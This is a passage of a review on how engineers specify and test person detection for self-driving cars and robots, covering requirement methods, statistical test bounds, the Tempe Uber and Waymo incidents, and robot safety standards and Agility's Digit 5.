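Another possibility is to use human performance as the standard. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues require a detector to ignore any change to a picture that would not affect what a person sees in it. For one street scene, they required the detector's output to stay the same when random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was added. YOLOv4, a widely used detector, failed with a variance of only 0.001. It mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the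 original picture.

Finding the extra car counts as a failure because the requirement is that the answer stay the same, whether or not it was right. A detector that never reported anything would pass every such test. The range of noise is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues used a formula to estimate what people can see, without asking anyone. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 changes a typical pixel by about a quarter of the full range (√0.067 ≈ 0.26), which most people would surely notice. They left open how to write a requirement for changes that no simple formula describes, such as different clothes.

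Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, used a description of pedestrians to find gaps in training data. The dictionary they consulted defined a pedestrian as someone who travels by foot, which excludes wheelchair users, so they searched millions of digitised books for words that often appear near "pedestrian" and filtered the results to 135. They added terms from five collections of pictures and turned the terms into short statements, such as that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair. The matching requirement is that the training set shall include pedestrians in wheelchairs. An earlier inspection of one widely used set had found none.

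They report that adding pictures chosen from the description improved detectors more than adding random pictures. However, words that appear together do not necessarily belong to the same category. "Motorist" also passed the filter, because people write about motorists and pedestrians in the same sentences. The method is also limited to kinds of pedestrian that somebody has already written about or photographed.

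### Requirements within an operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as place, light, weather and speed, in which a system is meant to work. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) chose British roads in daylight as their domain and assumed that people cross only at crossings. They required the car to stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and from this they derived requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find everyone on or near the crossing and locate each person to within 50 centimetres. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five.

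They chose 50 metres as the distance in which a car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses about 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car would stop in 3 seconds, at an average of 30 km/h, and travel only 25 metres. The requirement is therefore stricter than their reasoning calls for, which leaves a useful margin. An outsider can find this slip because the figures are written down, but nobody could find one like it in the weights of a network.

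Gauerhof and colleagues then compared a public set of street videos with their requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they lacked some British types of crossing. They showed no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The detector trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29% for people at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Writing the requirements was worthwhile because it revealed what the videos lacked. But several of the requirements specify a "sufficient range" of pedestrians or weather without defining "sufficient".

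Cameras also age, get dirty and work loose. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, therefore propose attaching a list of camera conditions to the 50-metre requirement. They sort the conditions into five groups, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. If any combination in one group can occur with any in the others, the total is

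72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 81 million.

This covers only the camera, before anyone considers the pedestrians. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for later the question of which combinations matter most.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public attempt to build a safety case on such requirements. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from a camera picture whether the object is a pedestrian. Among other requirements, the network must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 pictures within 80 metres.

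Borg and colleagues took false alarms seriously because unnecessary braking can also kill people. They judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, but thought the driver could usually still brake. The driver has almost no chance to counteract it when the car brakes for no reason.

In internal tests, the network missed about 0.3% of pedestrians within 50 metres, far below the limit. It raised too many false alarms, about four per 1,000 pictures, mostly for cones and spheres. Borg and colleagues then added a second network that rejects pictures unlike those used in training, and the rate fell to about one in 8,000. The remaining false alarms were real pedestrians whose bounding boxes were badly placed, so braking would have been right.

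These results apply only to SMIRK's narrow domain, a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The objects it had to tell apart from people were simple geometric shapes, and the internal test pictures included no children because the team had kept them for a later test. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even for this narrow domain, the safety case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

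The team also required 93% accuracy within 80 metres. They took this figure from a worked example in the guidance they followed and checked in their own tests that it was adequate, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

### Dummies and reflective clothing

Organisations that rate cars test them with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. A requirement based on such a test might be that a car on an unlit road must stop before touching an adult-sized dummy in its path. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, uses dummies, and a rule that US regulators issued in 2024 sets braking tests with them in daylight and darkness. Using a dummy avoids having to define a pedestrian, because testers can measure it, copy it and put it in the same place each time. But the dummy is a proxy, and a car that stops for it may still fail to stop for a person who looks different.

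The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, showed that clothing can affect whether a car hits a pedestrian. According to Automotive Dive, it tested three 2023-model-year cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, under different lighting. The dummy pedestrian wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips arranged like those on roadworkers' clothes (Planetizen, 2025). The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy when it wore the strips.

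The Subaru did much better. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that it stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore reflective strips under dim street lighting, and in that run it still slowed by more than 80%. The technology of 2023 could therefore recognise a dummy in reflective strips. The article also reports that the Mazda slowed less for the dummy in white when the road was better lit, which few people would have predicted.

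Reflective strips help drivers, particularly on the joints and limbs, where they make a moving person easy to recognise. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder for cars to recognise. The tests covered three cars, so they do not show how common the problem is. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which high-visibility clothing helped some systems at night and caused others to lose the pedestrian completely.

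Automatic braking is still useful despite both results. IIHS found earlier that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, although it makes almost no difference on dark roads. In AAA's night tests, the systems avoided none of the collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025. Rating organisations can encourage such progress by adding tests, and IIHS ratings now put more emphasis on performance at night. But somebody has to think of each condition before it can be tested, and a roadworker's strips were not an obvious choice because people assumed the strips could only help.

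### Requirements for the whole vehicle

Seshia's answer to his own question was to specify the whole vehicle before its recogniser. For an emergency braking system, he wrote

G (dist(vehicle, object) > Δ),

where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum distance. In words, the vehicle shall always stay more than Δ from any object around it. The requirement mentions neither cars nor pedestrians, and it does not refer to what the neural network receives or reports. It also separates errors that matter from those that don't. In one of Seshia's examples, a network misclassified several simulated pictures, but only some of the errors could have led to a collision.

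A simulator stores every object's position, so a program can check this requirement in every run. On a real road, somebody has to measure the distances another way. The definition of "object" also has to exclude falling leaves, or the vehicle will hardly move, and the requirement needs an exception for pedestrians who walk up to a stationary vehicle. To write such exceptions, engineers may have to bring back the categories that the requirement avoided.

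A whole-vehicle requirement also does not tell the people who build the recogniser how accurate it must be. Perception contracts try to supply this. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition, which uses the following terms:

- *x* is the true state of the system, such as the real distance to a pedestrian, and *R* is a set of safe states that the system must not leave.
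- *h*(*x*, *e*) is what the recogniser reports in state *x* and surroundings *e*, where *E* is the set of surroundings that the contract covers.
- *g* is the controller, which turns a report into an action, and *f* gives the next state that results from the present state and that action.

A perception contract *M* assigns to each state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable reports. It has to meet two conditions:

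1. Conformance: for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in *E*, the report *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*).
2. Correctness: for every *x* in *R* and every report *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is also in *R*.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 1 metre from a stationary pedestrian. At each step it moves forward half a metre if it estimates the distance at 2 metres or more, and otherwise it stops. Under the contract, the estimate must be within 0.4 metres of the true distance. The robot therefore moves only if the true distance is at least 1.6 metres, which leaves at least 1.1 metres after the step. This proves the robot's behaviour correct without describing what a pedestrian looks like.

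Nobody can prove conformance in this way. Conformance means that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, for any pedestrian in any of the surroundings covered. If a recogniser overlooks a wheelchair user and reports an empty pavement, it breaks the contract, and the proof no longer guarantees her safety. Miao and colleagues note that researchers check conformance only against collected data.

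Their own experiments used simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another car and keeps to its lane. They worked backwards from each report to the states that might have produced it, and had the car act as if it were in the most dangerous one. This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 situations where the original system had become unsafe. They think the other 12 may have failed because the recogniser did not conform to what the data had suggested. The correction made journeys only 2.8% longer on average, so the car did not stay safe by driving extremely slowly.

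### What each substitute specifies

The substitutes differ in whether they define the category, write the mechanism or set a test of success.

| Substitute | Defines the category | Writes the recogniser's mechanism | Sets a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on height, distance and hiding | Only narrows it | No | Yes, once somebody chooses a detection rate |
| Human performance | No | No | Only of consistency |
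| Structured description | Partly | No | Of the training data |
| Operational design domain | No | No | Yes |
| Dummy | Replaces it with an object | No | Yes |
| Whole-vehicle requirement | Avoids it | No | Yes |
| Perception contract | No | No | Yes, and states how accurate reports must be |

None of these attempts sets out the mechanism of a pedestrian recogniser. Salay and Czarnecki's obstacle detector comes closest, but it recognises obstacles. Most of the tests also depend on people to decide who is a pedestrian, often with a labelling guide. As with the household robot, making that decision is easier than choosing what to test.

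### Children in fog, and requirements that fall out of date

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, accept that nobody can write complete requirements at the start and use failures to improve them. They write the goal as

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*,

which means that if the assumptions *D* about the surroundings hold and the machine behaves as *S* describes, then it meets the requirements *R*. When a test fails, engineers can change any of the three.

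They tried this in a driving simulator with a braking system that used a small version of YOLOv5, an ordinary detector. One requirement was to always detect a pedestrian. With constant weather and no fog, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, whereas its detection of adults was fairly stable. Detection was worse in 50% fog, where the system missed the child in all five runs and sometimes detected the adult late.

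Bennaceur and colleagues then compared several remedies. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children prevented all the collisions in scenarios that had previously failed, and raised the share of successful stops in fog from 0 to 100%. The examples came from the same simulator as the test, so the improvement might be smaller with real children. If the fog result again came from five runs, it is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, because a system that fails 45% of the time succeeds five times in a row in about 5% of cases (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

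Another remedy kept the same detector and changed how the car braked. The car began to brake gently when the detector was only 30% confident and braked fully above 85%. It then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs instead of every run. A larger and more accurate detector was less successful. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute its late braking at short distances to slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per picture instead of 5.62. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so there was probably another cause.

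Engineers can also change *D*, for example by limiting how thick the fog may be. The argument then holds again without any improvement to the detector. Such a limit protects people only if the car can tell when the fog is too thick and then slows down, stops or hands over to a driver.

Requirements can also go out of date after engineers have agreed on them. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception for vehicles. "Requirements debt" is their term for the work that builds up when nobody corrects incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements.

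The interviews suggest several causes. Retraining a network changes its behaviour, but engineers may not update the document that describes it. A new camera can change the range or resolution on which other requirements depend. Systems that once only detected objects now also predict where people will walk, and some companies may rely on these predictions before anyone has specified how accurate they must be. One engineering manager said that his company at first had to consider only Euro NCAP's tests, but that individual countries now adjust them.

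Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are or whether they have caused accidents. They do suggest that a safety case can be sound when a company completes it but wrong after the next update. Conventional software has this problem too, but a programmer who edits a line of code knows which line has changed, whereas retraining can alter millions of weights at once.

### Newer standards and the 3/*n* rule

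ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But a camera and a network can both work as intended and still miss a child. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. In the draft that Borg and colleagues describe, a company identifies conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, tests the system in known hazardous situations, and searches for unknown ones. The company then estimates how likely the system is to encounter the unknown ones, and changes the system if the remaining risk is too high. The company decides how to gather the evidence and how to argue that there is enough of it.

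ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, the quality and completeness of its data, ways to limit the effects of its errors, and the evidence that a safety argument needs. These standards accept that engineers cannot check a learned recogniser line by line against a complete specification, so much more depends on testing. (Robots that work near people have safety standards of their own.)

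Testing can support a claim about rare misses only if there is a great deal of it. Suppose that a system meets *n* pedestrians, independently of each other, and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

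*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A company that wants to claim a miss rate below one in a million therefore needs 3 million encounters without a miss. If a car meets one pedestrian a minute, this takes 50,000 hours, or 500 hours for each of 100 cars. A large company could do that. But if the system misses one person, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs 4.7 million encounters. If engineers retrain the network, they cannot assume that the earlier encounters still count.

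An encounter here means a separate person in a separate situation, not a separate frame, since misses of the same person can repeat.

The bound also holds only for encounters like those in the sample. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, 3 million encounters include about 3,000 wheelchair users. With no misses among them, the bound for wheelchair users is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, although the bound for pedestrians in general is one in a million. To show that the system misses fewer than one in a million wheelchair users, the company would need 3 billion ordinary encounters, or it could seek out wheelchair users. If it tested only by day, the 3 million encounters put no bound on how often the system misses people at night.

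## Robots and vehicles among people since 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own records.

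### The Tempe crash

The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. Its software classified each object they detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted where it would go. The software recorded the following about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
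| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected her when she was roughly 110 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and could have stopped in about 40 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

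The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its prediction of her path depended on the classification. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal for that kind of object and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It could not work out a speed from a single position, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software relied on the typical goal. Vehicles and bicycles normally travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too, although she was walking across the road.

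Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, and it could do so only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB also attributes the failure to classify her correctly to the software's lack of any provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could have listed this situation in advance. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had used motorised dummies to train them for it.

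The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This gave the car a high threshold for acting, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the car failed to act. She was looking down towards her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. After the delay, the software sounded a warning and planned to slow down gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that would avoid the collision altogether.

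Hard braking could still have made the crash less severe. Based on the recorded speeds, the woman was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. If the car had started braking then, within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later let the braking build up four times as quickly, a change that would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

The software could have prevented the crash without a better recogniser. If it had kept the woman's past positions, it could have predicted the collision from them alone, because anything that keeps moving sideways towards a car's lane will reach it, whether it is a bicycle, a shopping trolley or a person. Uber later changed the software to keep past positions, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified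 her correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and avoided the crash.

The car also had Volvo's standard emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had a stake in these results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

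### Two Waymo cases

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet company, hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The taxi was empty, and she was crossing the road mid-block in a school zone, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that she had just got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and was hurrying across the road between that car and the one in front. She reported minor injuries.

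The recogniser seems to have worked. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports the safety board's preliminary findings that the taxi detected the child and braked heavily, with no evidence that it had been speeding. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the taxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her, and its model's prediction that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

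A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9.

So if the taxi had been doing just under 16 mph when it began to brake, and had braked evenly and just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of these before she appeared. Waymo's comparison therefore depends on how fast its imaginary driver was going. No detector that relies on the car's own line of sight can find a child who is completely hidden behind an SUV, so the car has to choose a speed that allows for a hidden child.

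Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, another Waymo taxi had stopped behind a school bus that was displaying its red lights and stop arms. Land Line reports that the taxi's software referred the doubtful case to a remote worker in Michigan with the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

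Waymo had already issued a recall over school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after the date Waymo said its corrected software was fully in place. The regulator is examining whether the correction worked.

### Keeping a distance from everything

Factories mostly use presence sensing around robots, which detects that something has come near without identifying it. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the machine, and the robot slows down or stops when anything enters a zone. The light curtain on a press is also a presence sensor.

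Engineers still have to decide how large the zone should be. ISO, the international standards body, published a rule for this in 2016 in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has now taken it in. In simplified form, the robot must begin to react when the distance to a person falls to

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *b* + *c*.

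Here *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed and *v*<sub>r</sub> the robot's, as they approach each other. The system takes time *t*<sub>r</sub> to react, and the robot then takes *t*<sub>s</sub> to stop, covering a distance *b* as it brakes. The last term, *c*, allows for how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor responds, and for measurement errors.

Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.4. If it slows evenly, it covers 0.2 metres while braking. With another 0.2 metres for intrusion and error, the distance is

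1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

Only the assumption about speed in this calculation requires a definition of a person. Someone running at 4 metres per second would need 2.5 metres.

The formula also gives a longer distance when recognition takes more time. Suppose the robot's makers add a neural network and have the robot watch for an extra half second before it decides that something is a person. The person and the robot both keep moving in that time, which adds 0.5 × (1.6 + 1) = 1.3 metres and doubles the distance.

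### Limiting the force of contact

A robot can also work without a recogniser if contact with it does no harm. ISO/TS 15066 gives guide values for the force that different parts of the body can bear, based partly on experiments in which researchers pressed on 100 adult volunteers until it began to hurt. For the chest, the value is 140 newtons, or 280 newtons for a brief bump.

The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. If the robot may exert a force *F*, its speed on contact must not exceed

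*v* = *F*/√(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>h</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>r</sub>.

The masses *m*<sub>h</sub> and *m*<sub>r</sub> are those of the body part and of the moving part of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the limit for a brief bump is

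280/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second.

That is less than half walking speed. The limit applies whether the arm touches a worker or a cardboard box, so the robot does not have to tell them apart.

The designer, however, has to predict which part of the body the arm might hit. The force limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher limit for a brief bump. An arm that would touch an adult's hip could hit a small child in the face, and the volunteers were all adults. Even a slow arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot" because the tool, the load and the workplace also affect whether contact is safe.

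### Boxes, pets and robots that fall

Both methods work well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. A robot that moves boxes around a warehouse cannot keep 1.3 metres away from everything, because it has to pick up the boxes. Its makers can put shelves and pillars on a map and have the robot ignore them, but this doesn't work for people, boxes and trolleys, because they move.

The makers could program the robot to stop for anything it recognises as a person, but it would then drive into any person it failed to recognise. They could instead have it stop for everything except what it recognises as a box. An unrecognised person would then stop the robot, but so would a torn carton or a coat on the floor, and someone crouching among the boxes might still be mistaken for a box. The second approach is safer but slower, and it still requires a recogniser. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* quotes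 a speaker from the American company Agility Robotics, who explains that a humanoid robot coming down an aisle must first recognise that he is "a human, not a stone pillar".

Pets make the problem harder at home. A robot that stopped whenever something was near it would get little done in a house with a friendly cat, and force limits based on adult volunteers may not protect a kitten. The Los Angeles Times describes how a Waymo taxi killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco in late 2025. The cat had been under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away. The car may have failed to sense the cat, rather than failed to recognise it, if none of its sensors covered the space underneath.

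Stopping can also be dangerous for a robot on two legs. The simplest emergency stop cuts the power. A robot arm with brakes on its joints then stays where it is, but a robot that balances on its legs falls over. An earlier version of Digit, Agility's two-legged robot, had its safety controller outside its body, and Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the robot would fall if communication failed. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling.

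Force limits offer little protection against a fall. The bump allowed in the chest example has an energy of about 1.6 joules. A robot that weighs 129 kilograms, like the latest Digit, with its centre of mass about 0.9 metres above the floor, would release

129 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 joules

if it fell flat. Only part of this would go into a person underneath, but even 1% would be about seven times the limit.

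A legged robot also needs more distance. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to stop and sit down safely, instead of 0.4 seconds to stop. A person covers 3.4 metres while the robot reacts and sits, so the distance rises from 1.3 to about 3.9 metres. If the robot could topple towards the person before sitting, the distance must also include its height of 1.8 metres. Few warehouse aisles are that wide, so the robot would often have to start sitting down when somebody appeared at the far end.

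Some companies give their robots wheels to avoid falls. The American company Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, according to a Wall Street Journal report on humanoid safety carried by the Indian newspaper Mint. The German company Neura Robotics instead designed its two-legged model to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance.

### What Agility claims for Digit 5

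Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. Earlier models had to work behind barriers. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility executive Daniel Diez says this limits sales because a customer with 150 robots would need 150 enclosures, each measuring 10 by 20, presumably in feet. Together they would take up about 2,800 square metres.

Agility says that Digit 5 is designed for "cooperative safety", meaning that robots and people share a space without barriers but at a safe distance. The term does not imply that they can safely touch. The robot looks for people with cameras and other sensors, and its detection software runs on an Nvidia computer made for safety functions. If someone comes too close, a separate safety controller triggers a response, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. The robot can move out of the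 way, stop or sit down. In Tangermann's (2026) *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Agility's chief technology officer says that the choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

A separate controller is a sensible precaution against faults in the main software, but it can respond to a person only if the detection software reports one. If that software misses someone in a dark coat behind a pallet, the controller will not respond.

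As of early October 2026, Agility does not appear to have published how often Digit 5 misses people. There also seems to be no public safety rating for its detection of people and no public independent test of the robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller in an earlier Digit met performance level d. Under the usual machinery standard, a safety function at this level fails dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. Like ISO 26262, this figure covers only malfunctions, not cases where a working network overlooks a person. A headline in Deploid's news listing *Agility Robotics* reports that Agility obtained a safety approval in November 2025, ten months before it unveiled Digit 5.

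Experience with earlier models does not fill this gap. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but behind barriers, so those hours include few if any tests of whether a robot notices a person. By the 3/*n* rule, Digit 5 would have to work for 3 million hours without dangerously missing someone to show, from experience alone, that such misses happen less than once in a million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total.

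Agility seems to know what is missing. Its stated principles are that makers should measure how well their detection software performs, find out why it fails, and keep checking after delivery for conditions that nobody anticipated. Shelton (2026), one of Agility's founders, told US senators in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Agility plans to give customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so it still has time to publish the data before then.

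Agility also plans to use equipment outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a portable stop button and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera can detect a person around a corner, where the robot's view is blocked, but it cannot help someone whom both the camera and the robot miss.

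### Standards for humanoids and service robots

No finished international standard deals specifically with robots that have to balance. ISO is preparing one, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), which was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. Mint reports that ISO expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so customers could be using it for months before the standard exists.

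Agility proposed the standard and helps to write it. This is normal, because few others have experience with such robots, but Agility also has an interest in rules that its own robot can meet.

European law may require outside scrutiny sooner. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Makers of many kinds of machine can apply the mark after checking the product themselves. From January 2027, however, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

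ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For homes and other non-industrial settings, the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots. These robots include mobile servants, machines that help people move, and machines that carry people. ISO has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots more generally.

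The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga argued that the categories in the 2014 version are confusing, partly because the line between a personal care robot and a medical device is unclear. Pericle Salvini, Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard, then at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in 2021 that the 2014 version does not deal adequately with robots in public spaces and called for a new standard. Most people near a robot in a public space have had no training and did not agree to be near it, and some are children.

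In 2022 Paez-Granados and Billard showed why children need separate attention. They crashed a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 metres per second, about jogging speed. They estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for the child, whereas the main risk for the adult was a broken shin. Keeping the impact speed below 1.5 metres per second would reduce the risks to under 5%. A robot that always moved that slowly would not need to recognise children, but its deliveries would take twice as long as at 3 metres per second.

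### Incidents with humanoids

Few injuries have been reported, which leaves little evidence for judging any of these designs. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. That is weak evidence of safety, because most of the robots in workplaces have been behind barriers or under close supervision.

Two incidents had become widely known by June 2026. A humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint's account gives no cause for the kick. The robot may have failed to recognise the child, but if somebody was operating it remotely, or it was repeating a fixed routine, it may not have been running a person detector at all. Investigators would need to know who or what was controlling the robot, and whether it had a working detector, before they could count the kick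 as a missed detection. The organisers let a child come within reach of a moving humanoid, which a barrier or a marked safety zone could have prevented.

### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in how much they require a machine to recognise and in what its errors cost.

| Design | What it must recognise | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a monitored zone | Nothing, since any object counts as a person | Serious injury if someone enters undetected | A short stop |
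| Slow robot arm with force limits | Nothing | Usually a bump | Usually none, since it need not stop |
| Driverless car | People, vehicles and signals, and where each may go | Death or serious injury | Sudden braking, perhaps with a car close behind |
| Legged robot in a warehouse | People among boxes, shelves and trolleys | A collision, or a heavy robot falling on someone | Lost time while it stops or sits |
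| Household robot | Adults, children and pets in any position | Injury to a child or pet | An unfinished chore |

A designer can also combine these methods so that fewer recognition errors cause injuries. Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot drives fast only when its scanner detects nothing nearby that is not on its map. When anything unexpected appears, the robot slows to a speed at which contact is harmless. It uses a recogniser only to decide whether it may speed up again, for example because the object is a parked trolley. If the recogniser mistakes a trolley for a person, the robot loses a few seconds. The robot can injure someone only if the recogniser mistakes a person for a trolley, and the designer can require much stronger evidence to let the robot speed up than to slow it down.
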